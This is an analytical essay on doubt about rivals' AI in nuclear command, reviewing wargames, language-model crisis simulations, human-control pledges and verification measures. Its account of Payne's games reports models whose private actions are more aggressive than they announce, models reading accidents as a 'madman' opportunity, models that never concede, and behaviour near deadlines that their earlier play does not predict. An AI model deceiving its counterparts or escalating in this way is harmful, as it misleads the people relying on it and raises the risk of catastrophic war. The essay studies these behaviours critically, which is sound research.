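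The informed players discussed attacking or deceiving the software that helped Purple's leaders analyse the crisis, hoping to slow events and give people time to respond. But if Purple's president used that software to judge whether a nuclear attack was coming, false data could be more dangerous than the loss of a few aircraft. Knowing more about a rival's AI therefore did not always lead the players to safer ideas. CSIS warns that attacks on a rival's algorithms could blind that rival and trigger a dead hand.

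By the third round, everyone thought Green and Purple were at war. The informed players chose limited strikes, which they saw as a signal to Purple's leaders and algorithms that there was still a way out. The others chose heavier strikes below the nuclear threshold. They argued that escalating would make Purple stop, and that a stronger conventional response would make up for what they did not know. The two groups' ratings of nuclear risk did not differ significantly, but in discussion the informed players worried more about a limited nuclear strike.

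This is the most direct experimental evidence that doubt about a rival's AI can lead to conventional escalation, but it does not show that doubt makes people more willing to start a nuclear war.

### How much the CSIS result can support

The difference in the third round could be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups: the mix of responses, their overall strength, the choice of targets, perceived nuclear risk in two rounds, and the final military response. If knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect on any of these and they were independent, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level.

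The first-round numbers are weaker. The 36 per cent figure matches 14 of 39 choices, or three choices by each of 13 players. The other group's figures also imply about 13 players, so the first-round data seem to cover around 26 of the 29 players. If all the choices were independent, a gap as large as the one at level 3 would appear by chance roughly 4 to 7 per cent of the time, depending on the test. But each player made three choices, so the choices may not be independent, and a gap could have appeared at any of six levels.

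Players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive player could have swayed several others. In the extreme case, the experiment compared only a few conversations, and one forceful advocate of "escalating to de-escalate" could have produced the difference in round three. The cyber-nuclear wargame avoided this problem by treating each team as one observation.

The small sample also makes the non-significant results hard to interpret. With about 14 players in each group, a standard test would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 25 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other, but it would usually miss a much smaller one. This study could easily have missed a 20-point difference in willingness to prepare nuclear forces, which would matter a great deal in a real crisis.

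Another problem is that the informed and uninformed players may have differed in more than their certainty. At one point CSIS describes Purple's AI in the informed players' version as "known and balanced", which suggests that they knew it was about as good as Green's. The uninformed players may have struck harder because they feared that Purple's AI was *better*, and might have done the same if they had known for certain that it was. Adding a group that knew Purple was ahead would help to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of fearing a better AI. CSIS recommends testing more levels of AI, including a rival with none.

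That missing group also limits the claim that AI is not inherently escalatory, which CSIS bases on the similarity between its two groups. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so comparing them can show only whether knowing more about a rival's AI changes people's choices, not what AI itself does to a crisis.

The game also covered AI throughout Purple's armed forces, intelligence agencies and foreign policy institutions, and did not vary how automated Purple's nuclear command was. One player may have been thinking about target-finding software and another about a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if leaders are killed. Because a mistake about nuclear launch would be more serious, doubt about whether it is automated could have a stronger effect or could make players more cautious.

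CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, especially from outside the United States, and that differences in age, gender and professional background may have affected the results. Purple was scripted to escalate regardless of what Green did, so no player saw restraint succeed. By the third round, this may have made force more attractive than it would be against a rival who could respond to a concession, but it does not explain the gap between the two groups, because both faced the same script.

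The third-round result is still useful because it fits the players' explanation that they were compensating for missing intelligence, which is a recognisable way for military planners to think. A larger study could well find the same effect, but this one is too small to show how strong or common it is.

### The RAND game and autonomy as a signal

Players may also use their own autonomous systems to influence what a rival believes. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes an exploratory wargame about a conventional conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. Players changed the autonomy settings of their forces to signal resolve and commitment. This resembles throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, except that a player can quietly change the setting back.

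The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation during the game. A system that reacts before its commander has considered the other side's move can turn a small encounter into a larger one, even if nobody wants this. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human deterrence signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. If so, a state that switches its forces to a more autonomous setting to look determined may also make them less able to detect when its rival gives way.

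RAND found that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, though replacing crewed forces with machines did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. A possible reason for the stronger deterrence is that an attack on a crewed ship kills people, which the attacker knows the other government will find hard to ignore.

These observations come from an exploratory game, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. The game also involved conventional weapons. A player who puts a drone on autonomous mode risks losing equipment or killing people by mistake, whereas doing the same with a nuclear launch system would risk national destruction. Players might therefore be much less willing to use nuclear autonomy as a signal, or might expect the signal to be far more frightening.

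### The Taiwan game with an AI weapon

A larger game came from the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, led by Jacquelyn Schneider, who also worked on the cyber-nuclear game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the game's design and compares the human players with language models. The 214 participants formed 48 teams, and their backgrounds included the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities.

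Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted a US aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. Teams recommended when the ships could fire and how autonomously a new AI-enabled weapon could operate. The researchers randomly varied how accurate they said the weapon was and how much training they said its crew had.

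In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Teams then planned a response to a China that, again by random assignment, wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

China's attitude affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Players seem to have cared more about the rival's intentions than about their own machine's reliability. If leaders judged a rival's machine the same way, they might pay less attention to its error rate than models of crisis stability assume they should. That is a considerable extrapolation, because people may trust equipment their own navy has tested and worry much more about an enemy's.

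The accident could have been a closer test if the researchers had reversed the roles. The American teams knew that their weapon had not worked as intended. A team representing China would have had to decide whether to believe that, and whether the next shot would be deliberate. Its position would have been much closer to A's when B's launchers start to move.

### When language models replace the players

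Other researchers have replaced some or all of the human players with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These studies concern how a machine might behave in a crisis, so they are relevant to doubt about a rival's software even though they don't involve human leaders who have that doubt.

Lamparth and colleagues gave the Taiwan scenario to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each arrangement they tested, they ran 80 simulated games in which a single model produced the discussion and decisions of a whole six-person team. Of the 21 possible actions they compared, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the human teams on ten, and GPT-4o, the most recent of the three models, on nine.

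The models were more restrained than people in some respects. In the first move, all three were more likely than people to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend using the AI weapon, but only for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the newer models to recommend firing at Chinese vessels and letting the AI weapon operate fully automatically. Calling a model "aggressive" or "restrained" overall can therefore obscure differences in the particular actions it recommends.

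Small changes in the instructions had effects a commander might not expect. When the researchers added the president's three priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The models may have given more weight to the first two priorities, which were about protecting Americans and their ships. The result suggests that an instruction to avoid escalation would not be a dependable safeguard on its own.

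The models also did a poor job of simulating different kinds of leader. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference even when they described the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The simulated discussions lacked real disagreement, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Asking a model how a nervous president would respond to an automated rival would therefore be an unreliable way to learn about real presidents.

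In another early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. That would be a particular problem for a rival, which needs some sign that a system is close to using force.

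### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games between more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the two players led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. The games lasted 329 turns, an average of about 16 each.

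On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The models received the options as verbal descriptions without numbers, so they had to infer which were more escalatory.

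Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table gives the share of appearances in which a model reached each level. Tactical use means firing smaller nuclear weapons in the fighting, and strategic war means a full exchange against the rival's homeland.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
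| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages for strategic war represent three cases, and Gemini deliberately chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action just below strategic war, and a random accident built into the game raised it to that level.

The models never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the opponent back off. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated 25 per cent of the time, falling to 18 per cent once tactical weapons were in use.

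If an automated B behaved like this, A could not count on ending the crisis by backing down, because B might never concede anything in return. A threat intended to stop B would also be more likely to provoke it. But the models may have refused to concede because of how Payne set up the contest. Every game produced a winner, and a losing model gained nothing by accepting a tolerable defeat. The models' task also ended with the game, so they had no equivalent of the careers and populations that human leaders have to think about after a crisis.

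### Deception, deadlines and accidents

The announcements were often misleading. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time overall. A rival who learned to trust Claude's statements from its early behaviour would have been misled later.

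Deadlines had an even larger effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline and never won, but when there was a deadline it used them in every appearance and won 75 per cent. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

In one game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Just before the end, Gemini predicted a large conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war. Gemini's record of its opponent's behaviour came mostly from turns when the deadline was not near.

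Similarly, A might observe B's decision software for years, in exercises and minor incidents, and see only restraint. If the software responds differently when B is losing and has an hour left, those observations could make A more confident without improving its ability to predict what the software would do then.

The game had a small probability of replacing a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only that model was told that the change was accidental, which created a problem that real governments would recognise. At least one such accident occurred in 86 per cent of games.

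In their written reasoning, the models sometimes described these accidents as an opportunity. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that this opened a "madman" window. Gemini produced similar reasoning about exploiting an unintended reputation for taking risks. An advisory program in B that reasoned this way might recommend letting A think a malfunction was deliberate, just when A most needed to know it was accidental.

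### What critics say about machine wargames

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models are not really wargames, which they see as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Games between models provide evidence about those models but very little about a crisis between human governments. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with acknowledging this and direct most of their criticism at commentators who drew larger conclusions.

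Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation. The writings on nuclear strategy that models learn from contain much more about threats, commitment and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Public statements make this worse, because governments have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter adversaries. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. The explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie recognise that it is hard to establish why a particular model behaved as it did.

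The explanation would also apply to software a government bought for its own use, if developers had trained it on similar material. Software that learned from statements designed to frighten adversaries might treat those statements as a guide to normal behaviour. The criticism therefore weakens Payne's games as evidence about people, but it does not make them irrelevant to an automated rival.

Payne also ran only 21 games, which give little idea of how much the outcome would vary if the same models replayed the same scenario. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play that Payne attributes to a model's personality may have come from the model following that description.

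### A benchmark with fewer nuclear strikes

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models differently and found much less nuclear use. Two of the researchers, Jensen and Atalan, had also worked on the CSIS games. The team wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied some of the wording and the country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

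In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

Payne's results differ from the benchmark's partly because he recorded whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, whereas the benchmark counted single answers. Even so, a model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independent of its other turns, would do so at least once in only about 27 per cent of 16-turn games. The models in Payne's games did so in 64 to 86 per cent of their appearances.

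Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole gap. The benchmark tested a single decision, with no opponent to respond to it. In Payne's study, the models faced a rival that might escalate repeatedly, and some were about to lose. Repeated play seems more relevant to a long crisis, but neither study shows which of these differences mattered most.

The benchmark is more informative about consistency. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this figure was 42 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

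Such variation would make it harder even for B to predict its own software's recommendations. If a program recommended a nuclear threat one time in five, a single test would miss this 80 per cent of the time, and five tests would all miss it 33 per cent of the time. A military customer could configure a model to vary less, but might then get the same bad recommendation every time.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use for North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A rival that tests the software in one country's role may therefore learn little about how it would advise another.

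Wording mattered less on average. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points and had smaller but significant effects on two other models. Jensen and colleagues also cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. Changing how people use a model can therefore reduce escalation without changing the model itself. But A would also have to guess B's instructions to its software, which would be even easier to hide than the software itself.

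These results are also limited because the scenarios had no correct answers and Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts to answer them for comparison. The fixed list of answers left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, though most of the alternatives they proposed resembled options already on the list.

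A could run the commercial model it believed B had bought and study its answers to the current crisis. This would help find possible failures, but B's version might have different instructions, documents and connections to other software. Jensen and colleagues warn that each configuration needs its own tests. A's leaders could therefore see their copy recommend a nuclear threat and raise their estimate of the danger, even though B's system would have recommended waiting.

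### What a wargame could establish about doubt

None of these machine studies shows how leaders behave when they are unsure whether they face a machine. Payne's models played national leaders facing other national leaders, and the benchmark had no opponent. Testing how that uncertainty affects leaders requires human players.

Panda and Reddie distinguish between games run to teach players and games run to answer a question. The second kind is valuable in nuclear strategy because there have been no nuclear wars between states to observe. These games often provide evidence about how players reason, such as which intelligence a team ignores or whether group discussion makes players more aggressive. By that standard, the conversations in the CSIS games may be more useful than the numbers. They show that experienced people can respond to doubt by sending surveillance, opening talks and striking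 harder, but not how often others would do the same.

A direct test would randomly give human teams one of three intelligence reports about a rival with known and equal military forces. In the first, officers check every nuclear alert. In the second, a program can raise the alert by itself. In the third, intelligence agencies disagree about which is true. Researchers could compare how often teams prepare their own nuclear forces, escalate with conventional forces, open talks or retreat.

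Suppose 10 per cent of teams facing officers and 30 per cent of teams facing a program recommended a nuclear alert. If agencies considered both equally likely, a rate near 20 per cent in the third group, which did not know which it faced, would suggest that those teams were averaging the two dangers. A rate well above 30 per cent would suggest that uncertainty itself frightened them, and a rate well below 10 per cent would suggest that it made them cautious.

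The opponent should also be able to respond. *Wargames as Data* (2023), a paper on the design of analytical games, describes how one-sided play weakens or removes the consequences of players' moves. A responsive opponent would let teams discover that a probe had caused an alert or that a retreat had ended one. AI might make this easier to arrange. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluates an AI system playing the opposing state in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Researchers could have some teams face such a system and others face people, without telling any team which it faced. They would lose some control over the experiment because an opponent that responds freely will treat each team differently.

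The main obstacle would be recruiting enough teams. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 30 per cent, researchers would need about 62 teams in each of the three groups, or 186 in total. With five players to a team, that is 930 people. Distinguishing 20 from 30 per cent would take nearly 300 teams per group. The cyber-nuclear game took two years to collect 115 teams in total. Having each team play all three versions would reduce the number needed, but players would soon work out what the researchers were testing.

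## Declarations, agreements and checks on human control

Governments have responded to worries about automated nuclear command mainly by promising that people will stay in control. These promises cover different parts of the process from sensing to launch, and none gives a rival a way to check compliance.

### What each state has promised

The broadest national pledge is still that of the United States, which committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" and "executing" a president's decision. The pledge covers the decision itself, transmission, launch, part of assessment and perhaps some sensing.

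A few months earlier, Britain, France and the United States had promised in a joint paper to maintain "human control and involvement" for the same range of actions. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. Its wording is also looser, since an officer who can only cancel an automatic alert is involved, and arguably in control, but is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Shanahan adds that the US State Department included the joint pledge in a draft declaration on military AI meant for many governments, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons.

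On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, so either country could let a program judge warnings and raise alerts without breaking it. It also does not specify when a person must make the decision. A leader who switched on a dead-hand system during a crisis could claim to have already made it.

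India took a similar position in October 2026, when its representative told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan, like Britain, France and the United States, has endorsed a 2024 document that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decision-making. The document came from an international summit on military AI.

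Russia has made no comparable pledge about AI. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president, but this leaves unclear what Perimeter could do if he were dead. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping people central to nuclear decisions. That is mildly reassuring, though experts cannot commit the government.

| State | Steps the promise covers | What it leaves open |
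|---|---|---|
| United States | Decision, transmission, launch; part of assessment | Which actions are "critical" |
| Britain and France | The same steps | Whether a person must approve each action or can only stop it |
| China | Decision | Everything before and after it |
| India | Decision | Everything before and after it |
| Pakistan | Nuclear decision-making, through the 2024 summit document | Which steps that includes |
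| Russia | Decision, through its doctrine rather than a pledge on AI | Warning software; Perimeter's current design |
| North Korea and Israel | No known pledge | Every step |

Most of these promises do not clearly cover dispersal. The automatic dispersal in the relay station example would not break the Chinese or Indian promise, because nobody had decided to use a nuclear weapon. Under the American wording, officials could argue about whether dispersal was part of "executing" a decision the president had not yet made. Dispersal could still convince A that an attack was coming.

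### Whether Washington has kept its pledge

The Trump administration has repeated the joint pledge. On 31 October 2025, a French diplomat speaking for all three governments told the UN disarmament committee that they reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control, according to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). Like the 2022 paper, the statement covered actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. In March 2025, the head of US Strategic Command told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making but keep the AI subordinate to human authority.

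These statements show that the policy has survived a change of president, at least on paper, but not how much an officer checks a warning that software forwards. Shanahan also worries about AI outside the nuclear system. An intelligence analyst might use a chatbot to draft an assessment that later reaches the president, who would not know that AI had helped shape it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any such use in assessments that support nuclear planning.

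Congress wrote a related principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This covers the transmission of orders and launch more clearly than the assessment that informs the decision. The provision is a statement of policy, and a foreign government would still have to take American compliance on trust.

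### The UN resolution and the objections to it

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a Mexican proposal on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

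The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is not legally binding. Its first operative paragraph demands human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". This demand is broader than any of the national pledges and would cover an automatic alert or dispersal. The second paragraph urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

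The difference between the two paragraphs matters for older forms of automation. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) uses "AI" for systems trained on large amounts of data, not ones that follow pre-programmed rules. By that definition, a dead hand that launched whenever three conditions held would not be AI. The first paragraph would still cover it, but a government could leave it out of the published policy requested in the second.

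Britain, France and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection is fair, because the text mentions benefits for disarmament but not for checking a missile warning. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Japan abstained for a similar reason, and that Switzerland voted in favour but also wanted more on how AI might reduce nuclear risk. But the resolution does not ban AI from nuclear command. A government could use software to identify false alarms and still comply, provided people controlled and oversaw the system.

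Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear states had done so among themselves. China's reasons for abstaining resembled those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan said the resolution ignored risks from AI outside nuclear command, as well as differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose. The point about disclosure is the most serious, because a state with a small arsenal and few backup links may lose more by describing its command system than a state with many submarines.

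Egypt complained that the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear states still did not support it. Switzerland noted that the text said too little about what human control requires for nuclear weapons or how the follow-up work should proceed.

State A should infer very little about B's automation from B's vote. Three governments that explicitly promise human control opposed the resolution, and India abstained before publicly endorsing the principle a year later. Some of the opposition was to UN involvement in AI more generally. The US delegation complained that a companion resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Washington had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

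### Talks since the resolution

The five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, was another chance to set common rules. States without nuclear weapons submitted a paper on emerging technologies before the 2026 conference. But the conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI in nuclear command.

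At a meeting in December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Washington announced the plans on 25 September after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the next exchange was due by November. The channel would help in a nuclear crisis only if warning officers could use it within minutes, and if both governments treated a false alert or a dispersal that no one had ordered as an AI incident.

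### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose B invites A's inspectors to confirm that an officer must approve every nuclear alert. B shows them an officer sitting at a console with an approval button. The inspectors can confirm that the console exists, but not that every alert requires approval through it.

The inspectors would also need to trace every route by which an alert order could reach B's forces, including the backups, in case a second program can send the same order without the officer. They would need to see the warning program's settings, such as what it does if the officer fails to respond within two minutes, and confirm that the version they examined was the one in use. To judge whether the officer had effective control, they would have to watch crews handle test alarms without the crews knowing they were tests. If a crew approved ten false alarms out of ten, the human in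 the loop would be providing almost no check on the program.

B has good reasons to refuse an inspection. With the program's list of attack indicators, A would know how to attack without triggering an alert, and with a map of the backup routes, it would know which cables to cut. An inspection meant to reassure A could give it the kind of exploit that most teams in the cyber-nuclear wargame were ready to use.

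Engineers could reduce the exposure with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, a new calculation will almost certainly produce a different string. A's inspectors could record the hash on one visit and compare it with a new one on the next, without reading the program. A matching hash would show that the file is the same, but not what the program does or whether another computer controls the alert. For continuous checks, A would have to leave its own equipment in B's command post, and B would reasonably suspect A of using it to spy.

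Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date. Arms-control treaties usually limit things like missiles and silos, which take months to build and are hard to hide, but B could remove an automatic mode before a visit and restore it from a copy afterwards. Surprise visits would help somewhat. If inspectors arrived on 12 random days a year and B used the automatic mode only during a ten-day crisis, they would have about a 28 per cent chance of arriving while it was on. But B would probably suspend visits during a crisis.

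A should therefore lower its estimate only slightly when B passes an inspection. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has automated its alerts. If B would always pass without automation and would pass 80 per cent of the time with it, A's estimate should fall to about 17 per cent after a pass. If the inspectors could catch half of all violations instead of a fifth, it would fall to about 11 per cent.

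### Partial measures

Governments could still reduce some of the doubt without opening their systems to inspection. Some measures address doubt about a system's design, others address doubt about its current setting or its behaviour, and some help a rival interpret a particular event.

| Measure | Doubt it could reduce | Doubt that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | What a promise of human control means | Whether the government keeps it |
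| Descriptions of procedures | Design | Whether the description is true and current |
| Demonstrations | Design, and some of the behaviour | Setting and behaviour in a real crisis |
| Notice of exercises and launches | Whether an activity is routine | Whether it is cover for an attack |
| Hotlines | Current setting and intentions | Whether the leaders know, and are telling the truth |
| Joint warning centres | Whether an alarm is false | How the rival's software will respond to it |
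| Agreement on incidents with autonomous systems | Whether an act was a malfunction | Whether the explanation is an excuse |
| Restraint in attacking command networks | The purpose of an attack on nearby targets | Whether someone has secretly entered the network |

Shared definitions would require the least from either government. Su and colleagues found that Chinese writers use "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for software and technical applications, whereas the American term covers a much larger set of functions and infrastructure, so the two governments could sign the same promise about it and mean different things. A list of actions that always require a person's approval would be more useful than another general promise. It could include raising a nuclear alert, dispersing launchers and transferring launch authority. CNAS recommends that Washington develop technical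 criteria for exactly how and when to keep people in the loop, which would be a good start.

A government could then publish a short description of who approves each action on the list. A rival could not verify the description, but a government that lied would risk exposure by its own officers, since insiders have been the best source on hidden automation. A demonstration could add a little evidence by showing that an officer can stop a process in the time available. But B would choose the scenario, and its software might behave differently if sensor readings conflicted.

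Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. In the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, advance notice of a launch failed to reach the people watching the radar. Software could solve that problem by matching each detection against a list of announced launches. But if the program automatically dismissed every launch on the list, an attacker could announce a test and use it as cover. An officer would still have to check that the number of missiles and their paths matched the announcement.

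Hotlines help only if people use them and can explain what their forces are doing. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, although the two armies had a hotline. With automated command, B's president might answer the hotline but be unable to explain why his launchers are moving. Each government could staff its hotline with an officer who can check the alert software and switch it off.

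A joint warning centre could help correct a false alarm before either side's forces reacted to it. American and Russian officers watched for missile launches together in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case the date change caused computer faults. Later in 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never did. If A's officers at such a centre saw B's satellites report an attack that A had not launched, they could immediately offer their own data. B might suspect a trick, but it would have another reason to wait for radar to confirm the attack or rule it out.

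A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea offers a model for autonomous systems. A modern version could require governments to say which vessels have no crew, keep them away from missile submarines and report malfunctions quickly. A government could still deliberately send a drone towards a submarine and blame the software. Requiring the owner to withdraw every drone of that type after a claimed malfunction would discourage this.

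Refraining from attacks on B's command networks would make A less likely to trigger B's automation, though A would learn nothing about how that automation works. India and Pakistan already exchange lists of nuclear facilities each year under an agreement not to attack them. A similar list of command sites would be harder to agree on, because many of the sites also support conventional forces and their locations may be secret. Governments could start with an agreement that covers only early-warning satellites. They could observe a missile strike on a satellite, but a cyber intrusion that violated the agreement might go undiscovered for years.

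Hotlines and joint warning centres seem the most promising of these measures in a crisis, because they can correct a particular mistake while there is still time. They are much less useful when only seconds are available, because a telephone call cannot settle a question that quickly. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

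### Making the doubt matter less

B can also protect itself against A's doubt without resolving it. In the earlier example of a fragile automated system, if A was 80 per cent sure that B had one, it did better to strike, at a loss of 40, than to wait. If a published description of B's procedures lowered that probability to 70 per cent, waiting would mean a loss of 41, so A would still do better to strike.

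Suppose B instead added protected communication links and sent more submarines to sea, so that A would lose 60 by striking first. A could never lose more than 50 by waiting in this example, so it should wait however suspicious it was of B's software. A would have to believe that the submarines and links would survive, but it can observe submarines leaving port and new antennas more easily than changes to a program. The main drawback is the price, which a poor state may be unable to afford. A might also see the new submarines as a threat and build more of its own weapons.

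More time to decide would reduce the harm from errors that neither government had predicted. Governments could gain time by keeping missile submarines away from each other's coasts, as in the model by Barrett and colleagues. The extra minutes help whether a person or a program made the mistake, if the government uses them to check for errors. If B responded by adding more automated steps before calling its president, the benefit would shrink.

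Ending launch on warning would go further. If B retaliated only after nuclear explosions, a program that mistook sunlight for missiles could not by itself cause a launch, so A would have much less reason to worry about B's warning software. A promise to wait would be hard to verify, but B could support it by storing some warheads away from their missiles, so that those missiles would take hours to prepare for launch. India has called for such steps at the UN since 1998.

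Critics of these steps worry that in a crisis, A might see B putting warheads back on its missiles and strike before B had finished, or B might do the same to A. This is a strong objection to taking a whole arsenal off alert, but a much weaker one if submarines at sea remain ready. States without such submarines would take a greater risk by giving up launch on warning, and they may also be the most tempted to automate. They would probably need more survivable forces before they accepted the change.

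### The case for ambiguity

Some doubt about a rival's command system may prevent war. If state A believed that killing state B's leaders would stop retaliation, it might try a decapitation attack in a severe crisis. A slight suspicion that B has a dead hand could be enough to deter A.

Suppose A expects to lose 45 by waiting, 40 by attacking a B with no dead hand, and 95 by attacking a B with a working one. If *a* is the chance that B has a working dead hand, A's expected loss from attacking is 40 + 55*a*, which exceeds the loss from waiting once *a* is above about 9 per cent. B could therefore discourage A from attacking by refusing to say whether it has a dead hand, without building a machine that might malfunction. Full openness would remove this protection and might also help A plan its attack.

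This is a good argument for a state whose leaders or communications are vulnerable. But it depends on A believing that the hidden system would act only after an attack. If B's silence also leads A to think the system might launch on a false warning, waiting becomes more dangerous too. Suppose A would expect to lose 80 by waiting if B had that kind of system. The suspicion needed to keep A from attacking would then rise from 9 to 25 per cent.

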